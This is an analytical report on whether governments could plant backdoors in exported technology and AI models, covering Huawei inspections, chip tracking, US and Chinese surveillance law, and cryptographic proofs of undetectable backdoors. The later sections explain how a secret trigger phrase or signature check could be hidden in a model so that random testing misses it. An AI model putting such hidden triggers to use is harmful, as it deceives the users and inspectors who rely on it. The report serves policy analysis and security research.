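The Chinese company Huawei is one of the world's largest makers of telephone network equipment. In October 2012, after an 11-month investigation, the US House Intelligence Committee advised American companies to avoid equipment from Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE. In its published report, the committee mainly argued that the two companies had given evasive answers about their ownership, finances and ties to the Chinese state. It did not take the equipment apart, and admitted that it lacked the expertise to review particular products. It put further material in a classified annex. Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims* quotes Huawei's reply that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns, which is a fair criticism of the published report.

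The NSA broke into Huawei's network and reached the company's email and source code, according to documents from Edward Snowden that the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on in March 2014. The agency wanted to find links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and to learn how to spy on other countries through the Huawei equipment they had bought. None of the published documents shows a backdoor that Huawei had planted.

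Britain already had a great deal of Huawei equipment in its networks and chose to inspect it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff of about 40 held the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supervised the work. The inspectors could read Huawei's source code and test its products on copies of British operators' networks, which is more access than most foreign buyers of any technology have had.

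Programmers write source code, which other programs turn into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. A supplier could therefore show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from different code. To rule this out, HCSEC tried to build its own binary from the source code and check that it was equivalent to the one Huawei shipped.

Eight years after the centre opened, it still could not match the source code it inspected to the software in use on any useful scale. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board attributed the problem to how Huawei built its software. The build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, some of the tools were out of date, and some gave different results from the same input. The inspectors had achieved a repeatable build of one broadband product, but British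 operators could not install that version because it didn't work with the rest of their software. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code running in British networks.

In 2018 HCSEC evaluated 39 Huawei products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. These included default passwords, weak cryptography and programs that let an over-long message overwrite their memory. Some serious flaws found in earlier evaluations remained in newer versions. An attacker who knew about the vulnerabilities and could reach the equipment might have been able to read users' traffic or shut down part of a network. The NCSC attributed these problems to "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

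People on both sides of the Huawei argument have read too much into that last judgement. It covers only the defects that the inspectors found. It doesn't show that Huawei's products contain no backdoor, and the inspectors could hardly have shown that when most binaries hadn't been matched to source code. It also doesn't mean that Chinese agencies couldn't have used the flaws. The judgement seems sound, because hundreds of elementary errors that any competent criminal could use would be a strange way to give one government secret access. But a single planted vulnerability would be very hard to distinguish from the other errors.

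Inspection got results once Huawei had a reason to cooperate. By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the inspectors had matched eight builds to their source code. They had also found critical flaws in fixed-line network equipment, and British operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The NCSC knew of no one having exploited these flaws in Britain, and it again saw no sign that the Chinese state was behind them. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021), in 2020 Huawei fixed everything the centre reported, but the general quality of its products had not improved.

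The inspectors' workload also grew because Britain's four operators ran five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019. Huawei said the versions came from one global product line, but the centre had no evidence of that, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries.

In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The official reason was that new American sanctions had forced Huawei to redesign its products without American technology, and the NCSC doubted that it could still inspect them well enough to vouch for them. The government did not claim to have found a backdoor.

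The equivalent of HCSEC's test for an AI model would be to retrain it from the developer's data and compare the weights. This would cost as much as the original training, and developers rarely hand over the data. Even with the same data and code, retraining would probably produce different weights, because tiny differences in the order of the arithmetic grow over a long training run. A government that set up a centre like HCSEC for AI could therefore read the developer's training code and still have no practical way to prove that the published model came from it.

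### Supermicro's motherboards

A 2018 accusation looked much easier to check because it concerned a physical object. In *The Big Hack*, a Bloomberg Businessweek cover story, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny chips to the server motherboards of Supermicro, an American company, during manufacture in China. Citing 17 unnamed people, they wrote that the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

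They described an implant connected to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators operate a server remotely even after the main system has crashed, so anyone who controls it controls the server. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a component on the line between this controller and its memory could alter the controller's program as it loaded. He showed that the attack was feasible but did not show that it had happened.

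Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards, including the type in the article, and it found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Bloomberg has never produced an implanted board for others to examine.

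A clean sample can't refute a claim that agents targeted selected customers, so the examination is weaker evidence than Supermicro suggested. The missing board is a bigger problem for Bloomberg, because a software update wouldn't remove a hidden chip and dozens of companies supposedly had one in their data centres. After eight years, it is more likely than not that the central claim was wrong, or at least badly garbled. Even so, ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news article from November 2026, mentioned the allegation in connection with a chip-smuggling case that also involves Supermicro servers.

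The best-documented operation of this type is American. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted network equipment bound for foreign customers, installed hidden implants and sent the equipment on. A photograph shows staff opening a carton from the American manufacturer Cisco, which said it had not known about the interceptions. A state can therefore plant a backdoor in a product without ordering its maker to do anything, and an inspection at the factory would miss it.

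### Nvidia's H20 and chips that report their location

China has accused an American supplier with even less public evidence. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator published no test of an H20, but according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, it claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

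The regulator had some reason to be suspicious. In May 2025 members of both parties in Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which was meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips into China. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to their chips and required them to report any diversion or tampering. The sponsors said that the technology already existed. The bill shows that some American politicians wanted trackable chips and thought they were feasible, but not that the H20 could be tracked. If anything, a proposal to make location tracking compulsory suggests that chips on sale did not yet have it.

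Nvidia answered within days. Its reply appeared in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the chips contained any of the three. Also addressing policymakers in Washington, he argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers". He distinguished it from a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner controls and can leave off. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip for which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

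Reber also wrote that until recently everyone had agreed that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them. His own example contradicts this, as do the export-grade ciphers of the 1990s. His denial about the H20 is roughly as good evidence as any supplier's, because Crypto AG would have said the same thing as an honest company.

A chip would be harder for inspectors to examine than a telephone exchange. The H20 has tens of billions of transistors, and nobody outside Nvidia has the full design. Chinese engineers monitoring a server's network traffic would notice if an H20 inside it regularly reported its position, but not if the chip had a dormant function that waits for a command. China has plenty of H20s and good laboratories, so the lack of a published finding is slight evidence in Nvidia's favour, though the regulator might keep a discovery secret.

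Later events showed that tracking was more practical than the industry had suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025 the company had launched Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Customers know they are running it, so it shows what Nvidia can build but is not evidence for or against a hidden function in the H20.

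The tracking method that engineers discuss most relies on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer in its place. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server's message, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be near a server in Singapore.

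The bill has since become looser and much more likely to pass. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text, which gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose between methods that include periodic on-site audits, so the chips might not have to send any signal. In early December, congressional leaders cleared the bill for the final version of the annual defence act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Bloomberg). Congress still had to pass that act, as it has every year for half a century. The same week, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence.

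Any tracker under the bill would be disclosed, and the bill wouldn't let anyone disable a chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected. That would give the United States an off switch, although a declared one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that even location checks would give attackers a new way in. The history of export-grade encryption supports the general point, but how much risk a tracker adds depends on its design, since a chip that only signs a timing message exposes far less than one that obeys a command to stop.

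### Buses and power inverters

Recent tests of Chinese buses and inverters found remote access. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL, both electric. It tested them underground, where outside radio signals could not interfere. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. It could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates this way. Contrary to a common fear, the Yutong's cameras had no internet connection.

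Yutong replied that it obeyed local law and used data from its vehicles only for maintenance and improvements. Ruter reported no case of Yutong stopping a bus. The comparison with VDL is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Dutch bus was older and manufacturers everywhere have been adding remote updates to new vehicles. A new European or American electric bus might well have done the same as the Yutong.

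Inverters convert current from solar panels into the form the electricity grid uses, and many connect to the internet so the manufacturer can maintain them. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese inverters*, that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication equipment, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall a power company uses to block traffic to China. Switching off enough inverters at once could destabilize the grid.

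This finding is more suspicious than Ruter's because the documents didn't mention the radios, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. No one has published a photograph, a model number or a record of what the radios transmitted. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not have a malicious purpose. Manufacturers often buy ready-made circuit boards with parts they don't need, and write poor manuals. China's embassy in Washington accused the Americans of smearing Chinese infrastructure.

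### Capability and intent

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone's Italian branch had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei home routers in 2011. Vodafone confirmed that there had been vulnerabilities but said that the supposed backdoor was Telnet, an old and insecure program for logging in to a device remotely, which many manufacturers used for diagnostics. Huawei had said it would remove the program, but Vodafone's testers later found it still there. Huawei may have been hiding a backdoor, or its engineers may have needed Telnet to set up the routers and its managers may have promised too much.

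Inspectors can look for signs of intent, but most are ambiguous. For example, a flaw that only its maker can exploit, like the one in Dual EC, looks more deliberate than a default password. But a properly designed update system also gives its maker exclusive access, because it keeps criminals out by accepting only software signed with the manufacturer's secret key. When Yutong secures its connection to its buses against outsiders, it also makes its own control over them more exclusive.

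A supplier's willingness to repair a flaw is also weak evidence of whether the flaw was planted. Huawei fixed what HCSEC reported in 2020, as an honest company would, but a company caught planting a vulnerability would also fix it and could call it a bug. Concealment is better evidence. An inverter's radio would be difficult to explain as a leftover part if it had encrypted its traffic to an undisclosed address or switched itself off whenever someone opened the case. The public record of these disputes contains nothing of that kind.

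Even when someone remotely disables exported equipment, a state may not be involved. Reuters reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States in November 2024, and linked this to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken American-made John Deere farm machines from a dealer in occupied Ukraine, then found that someone had locked them remotely. Both manufacturers could have built the function without espionage in mind. A government could still order a company to use such access years after its engineers had installed it for maintenance, and inspecting the product would not reveal the order.

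## What each government could order, and what it would gain or lose

A government that wanted a hidden function in an AI product would normally need the developer's help, and its laws affect how easily it can get that help and keep it secret. Those laws may give it any of four separate powers: to demand data that a company holds, to demand help with access to a user's communications or machines, to demand a change to the product, and to cut users off. The United States and China can both clearly demand data and cut users off. A backdoor usually requires a change to the product, and the law in both countries is unsettled on whether the government can demand one.

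### Demands for data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the main American law for collecting foreigners' data from American companies. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* allows the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to authorise up to a year of collection against foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. They first send their rules for choosing targets and handling the data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The court reviews the rules but doesn't approve individual targets. The two officials can then send written directives to "electronic communication service providers".

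A company that hosts an AI model for foreign customers is probably such a provider. The term includes businesses that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which fairly describes a model behind an API, though no published ruling has applied the term to one. Congress widened the term in 2024. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-27* (2024) added any other service provider "who has access to equipment" that may carry or store communications. The digital-rights group EFF objected that this could include landlords and maintenance workers, and cited a New York Times report that the dispute behind the change involved a data centre. US orders may therefore also reach a foreign firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model in a rented American data centre.

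Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire, and the court's latest approval runs to 17 March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In early December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described Congress as divided over renewal. The dispute is mostly about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages, and few of those involved want to protect foreigners. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally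 have to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, which would be hard to show about an ordinary foreign engineering firm, for example.

For criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Investigators with an American warrant could therefore obtain a German hospital's prompts from an American provider even if the model runs in Frankfurt. The act covers data that already exists and does not require a company to redesign anything.

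The *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) sets out much less procedure. In the English text, Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require what China Justice Observer (2020) translates as "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". Neither article mentions a court or limits the targets to foreigners. An agency that wanted a foreigner's conversations with DeepSeek's hosted model would face no obvious legal obstacle. The American counterintelligence office NCSC (2023), which is unrelated to the British NCSC, warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese employees of American companies to help. This is a rival government's reading, but Article 7 does apply to every citizen.

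### Help with access

A Section 702 directive can require a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", secretly and with as little interference with its service as possible. The government pays the company and protects it from lawsuits. This wording is broad, but it covers only help with acquiring information. It would easily cover an order to copy one customer's prompts to the NSA. An order to make a coding agent write flawed software for a foreign ministry, or to make a model fail in a war, would be much harder to justify under it. Article 14 of the Chinese law sets no limit on purpose beyond "intelligence work".

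China also collects vulnerabilities that nobody planted. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its hardware or software has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Whoever finds the flaw generally may not publish it before a repair is ready, or give the details to any foreigner except the manufacturer. Repairs often take weeks, so the ministry knows about many flaws while users are still exposed. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how these reports travel from the ministry to other bodies, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but Microsoft had seen the attacks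 without seeing what companies reported to the ministry.

In late 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other products use to keep records. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the program's maintainers at an American foundation, as engineers normally do.

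The rule clearly applies to client software and to the programs that run a model, but it is less clear whether it covers a weakness in the weights, such as a prompt that makes an agent ignore its instructions. American law imposes no equivalent general duty, but American agencies find and buy vulnerabilities and then decide, through an internal review, whether to tell the manufacturer. A state that already knows of many accidental flaws it can exploit has less need to plant new ones.

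### Orders to change a product

The best-known American attempt to make a company change its product ended without a final ruling. In 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock the iPhone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without this protection or the delays between guesses. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone accepts system software only if Apple has signed it with a secret key.

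The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden was and whether the investigators could manage without the company. Apple argued that writing software to defeat its own security was a far heavier burden, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. A judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a similar case. The day before the California hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party might be able to open the phone, and soon dropped the case. The California order concerned one phone, whose owner, the attacker's employer, had agreed to the search. A secret order to put a trigger into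 a model that millions of people use would require a much broader reading of the act.

In October 2016, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built a program in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for characters that US intelligence officials had specified. Yahoo called the article misleading and said that the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted an existing spam filter under an order from the surveillance court. If these accounts are right, a state ordered a company to add a hidden function that gave the state access users didn't know about, which is a backdoor as this report uses the term. The supplier of a hosted AI model could search prompts in the same way.

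The 1950 Defense Production Act lets the president put government contracts ahead of others and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires. Congress wrote it for steel and factories, and it would be an odd basis for ordering secret sabotage. But in February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to the National Law Review, the president instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, but a court blocked parts of this action in March.

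Experts disagree about whether Beijing could lawfully order a similar change. In a 2018 statement that Huawei gave to the American communications regulator, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun said that no Chinese law authorised the government to make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors. Some provisions support them: Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires cooperation only "in accordance with the law", Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of organisations, and the Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers to install malicious programs. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that these limits mean little if a company cannot enforce them against the security services. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) called the intelligence law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw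 a shift "from defense to offense", meaning from a duty to guard secrets towards a duty to help collect them.

Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law centre argues instead that foreigners read too much into Article 7 and that the text matters little, because the party's hold over companies never depended on it. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* similarly describes the law as a codification of existing practice that also adds new principles. Clarke argues persuasively that the text offers a company little protection. But if Beijing could already pressure its companies before 2017, Article 7 is poor evidence that it has started planting backdoors since. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes well beyond the law's wording when it claims that the party announced it would compel citizens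 and companies to steal secrets.

### Cutting users off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them days earlier, and officials were worried about the models' hacking ability. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, the administration had just asked developers to submit new models to 30 days of voluntary testing, and Anthropic had released Fable without submitting it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government offices in allied countries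 lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

A second letter on 26 June exempted some "trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. FDD reports that the department cancelled its restrictions on both models after three weeks, but The National Law Review wrote later in July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic kept some limits of its own. The government never published either letter. It had also used an unpublished letter of this kind in April 2025 to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The public learned about that order from Nvidia's report to investors.

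The June order shows that the United States can cut off access to hosted models and is willing to do so to allies. It was not a backdoor, because nobody hid a function in either model. The letter was confidential, but its effect was impossible to hide, so the episode is weak evidence about whether an order with invisible effects would become public. Anthropic's difficulty in sorting its customers suggests that singling out all foreigners is harder than it sounds, though singling out one foreign ministry with its own account would still be easy.

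Beijing has been preparing a similar power. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on their models. On 16 October the ministry published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's list of controlled technologies, many of them in AI. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that analysed the draft, counts 14 outright bans and 26 technologies that would need an export licence. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights and core technology if the model met any one of these tests:

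- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as general performance, safety, training efficiency or the volume of use.

No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four were over the size limit. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, so officials could apply the ranking test to almost any successful model. The ministry said the licences would not apply to technology that is already public, including published weights. As of mid-November the licences and bans were still a proposal, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies had applied from the first day. The registration form includes a question about exports made without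 a contract, which may be meant to cover the free publication of weights.

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen. The companies were probably responding to the draft rule, which would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, though American developers had restricted their own models for similar reasons. A government can evidently influence what a model can do without a final rule. However, these changes make the models less dangerous to foreigners, and a company would take a far greater risk by granting an informal request to harm its customers.

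Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the flow of models continue while making clear that it can stop it. Beijing can cut off access to future models and to anything that Chinese companies host, but not to weights that foreigners have already downloaded.

### Whether a company could refuse

An American company that objects to a Section 702 directive can petition the surveillance court to set it aside. A judge initially reviews the petition within five days and normally has to decide a serious challenge within 30. The judge can set the directive aside only if it is unlawful. Petitions are sealed, and the government can show the judge evidence that the company never sees. The company can appeal as far as the Supreme Court, but it is in contempt if it disobeys the surveillance court.

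Yahoo tried this in 2008, when an earlier version of the law had expired. The court held that the directive was still valid, as the Brennan Center recounts in a paper on the present lapse. The public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the case, and documents released in 2014 showed that the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day if Yahoo kept refusing. These rights protect the company but not its foreign customers, who are neither notified of the case nor represented in it.

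A Chinese company has no comparable court. It can complain to higher authorities that an agency has exceeded its powers, but Chinese law bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Someone who obstructs intelligence work can face 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Chinese companies sometimes resist the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. That was a commercial dispute, and there is no public example of a Chinese company refusing an intelligence order. Such a refusal would be unlikely to become public, since the company would have to keep the order secret.

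The two systems therefore differ most when a company wants to fight its government in public. Apple and Anthropic both openly defied their government and stayed in business, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba doing the same over a matter of state security. The systems differ much less when a company would rather cooperate, because a willing developer in either country could accept a secret request without any judge hearing about it.

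### Weaknesses that "nobody but us" can use

A government with a cooperative developer would still have to worry that others might use the backdoor. Intelligence officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that they believe only their own side can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, told the Washington Post in 2013 that if exploiting a flaw would take four acres of supercomputers, the agency may conclude that no rival can do it and leave the flaw unrepaired. An agency can also have sole use of a weakness because it holds a secret number, as with Dual EC, or because it controls a particular cable. The judgement depends on rivals' abilities at the time, which may improve while the flaw is still in use.

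Such judgements have a poor record. An outsider took control of Juniper's weakness by changing a few constants. The NSA also kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for more than five years and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. An unidentified group published the tool in April 2017. Within about ten weeks, North Korean hackers had used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and Russian military hackers had used it in another that did billions of dollars of damage. The NSA found this flaw rather than planting it, but a thief could use a planted one just as well.

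Even openly declared access attracts intruders. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to design their systems so that police can carry out wiretaps. In 2024 American officials confirmed that hackers working for China had broken into several of these companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

A long random phrase could serve as a NOBUS trigger in an AI model, because no outsider would guess it. Using it would be risky, though, because somebody has to send the phrase to the model, whereas the secret number behind Dual EC never has to leave the agency's computers. The victim's software may keep a copy of every prompt, and anyone who found the phrase in those records could use it on every other copy of the model. A trigger that worked like a digital signature, valid for one message only, would avoid this but make the backdoor much more complicated.

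If the Chinese government ordered a backdoor in an open model, an American analyst who discovered the trigger could use it against companies and ministries in Beijing that run the same weights. The US government could largely avoid this risk by limiting a backdoor to the hosted service that one foreign customer uses.

### Gains and costs

A backdoor's value to an intelligence agency depends on what the agency can already get by other means. The United States can compel American companies to hand over the prompts that foreigners send to hosted models, so a backdoor in the weights would add almost nothing for ordinary spying. China can do the same with Chinese hosted services, but it gets nothing from a Chinese model that a foreign bank runs on its own machines. Only something hidden in the model or the software around it could change that. China therefore has more to gain from a backdoor in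 weights than the United States does, though one would be harder to use without a connection to the model.

For leverage in a war, Washington can cut off a hosted model by sending the company a letter, but Beijing would need a dormant function to disable weights that foreigners already have. Both governments have shown an interest in preparing to disable an adversary's systems. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis, which China denies. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the United States had prepared a plan, Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defences and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed. Both cases involved breaking into other people's networks rather than planting something in an exported product, but the motive would be the same.

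The most obvious loss would be exports. After the Snowden leaks, an American think tank estimated that US cloud companies could lose up to $35 billion over three years. They still came to dominate the European market because customers had few good alternatives, and many Crypto AG customers kept buying through years of rumours. Customers for AI models have more choice. FDD, a think tank critical of Beijing, says the "self-induced whiplash" of the June order pushed more American firms towards Chinese models. President Macron warned at the G7 summit that such shutdowns would hurt the American AI companies themselves. Chinese companies have even more at stake. They won foreign users by offering models that anyone can inspect and run without trusting the supplier, so a proven backdoor in one company's model would damage them all.

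Staff could also expose a backdoor. Yahoo's security team found the email scanner within weeks, according to Reuters, and at first thought hackers had installed it. The company's head of security resigned, and told colleagues that a programming mistake could have let hackers read the stored messages. AI developers employ many people to look for strange behaviour in models, and these people often change employers. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, used to work at OpenAI. A Chinese employee would take a greater personal risk by talking, but could still do so after moving abroad.

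### How likely a state is to do it

The best reason to expect a backdoor is that governments have accepted these risks before. The CIA ran Crypto AG for decades, used it to spy on allies as well as enemies, and judged the results worth it. A backdoor in an AI model would be more valuable, because ministries and companies now give models private documents, and agents can act on the machines that hold them. A planted vulnerability would also be easy to deny. A government might also reason that its rival is doing the same, or that foreigners already distrust its products so much that it would gain little by being honest. Many countries excluded Huawei without proof of a backdoor, so Beijing may think it has already suffered some of the damage that discovery would cause.

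Both states have easier methods, which is the best reason to doubt that either would order a backdoor. They can demand data from hosted services, collect accidental flaws, or break into a target directly, all without damaging a product that their own economy depends on. A backdoor in published weights would leave lasting evidence abroad, and the developer's next model might not contain it. A government would lose less by waiting, since it can order a malicious update when a crisis makes the update worth the loss.

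The second argument counts much more against a backdoor in every copy of a model than against a temporary change to one foreign customer's hosted service or a special update for a few machines. These targeted changes would expose few bystanders and leave little for outsiders to find. American suppliers have more opportunities to make them, though Chinese suppliers could do so through their apps and cloud services.

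## What theory says about backdoors that cannot be found

A backdoor aimed at one customer would leave little to find, but a determined inspector might still find it. Since 2022, cryptographers and computer scientists have proved that nobody could find certain backdoors with any realistic amount of computing, provided that some widely believed assumptions about cryptography are true. Each proof applies only to particular kinds of model and inspector.

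### What a clean test shows

Suppose a ministry tries a model on 30,000 random prompts and every answer is fine. If the model gave a bad answer to a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of 30,000 good answers would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. For p = 1/10,000 this is about 5 percent. The ministry can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 in 10,000 random prompts gets a bad answer. That is a useful guarantee against ordinary faults, though a service that handles a million prompts a day could still give bad answers to 100 of them.

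The same test is nearly worthless against a hidden trigger. If a backdoor responds only to one secret string of 128 bits, a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting it. A machine that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a 1 in 800 billion chance of finding it. The ministry's bound is still correct for the backdoored model, but it applies only to prompts drawn at random, and an attacker would send the trigger deliberately.

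*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple backdoor for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor divides the numbers in the input into n groups and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. It activates only if all n results match a secret pattern. An input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching a randomly chosen pattern, but someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. But an inspector can read the pattern in the network, and an outsider who sees enough triggered inputs can work it out.

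### A trigger that works like a signature

A digital signature removes the second weakness. The signer generates two keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. A program uses the secret key and a message to calculate a number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message. Nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

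Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. The check treats one part of each application as a message, another part as a signature, and one bit as the answer the company wants. If the signature is valid, the model gives that answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. The company can then sell approvals by telling applicants how to alter unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the loan amount.

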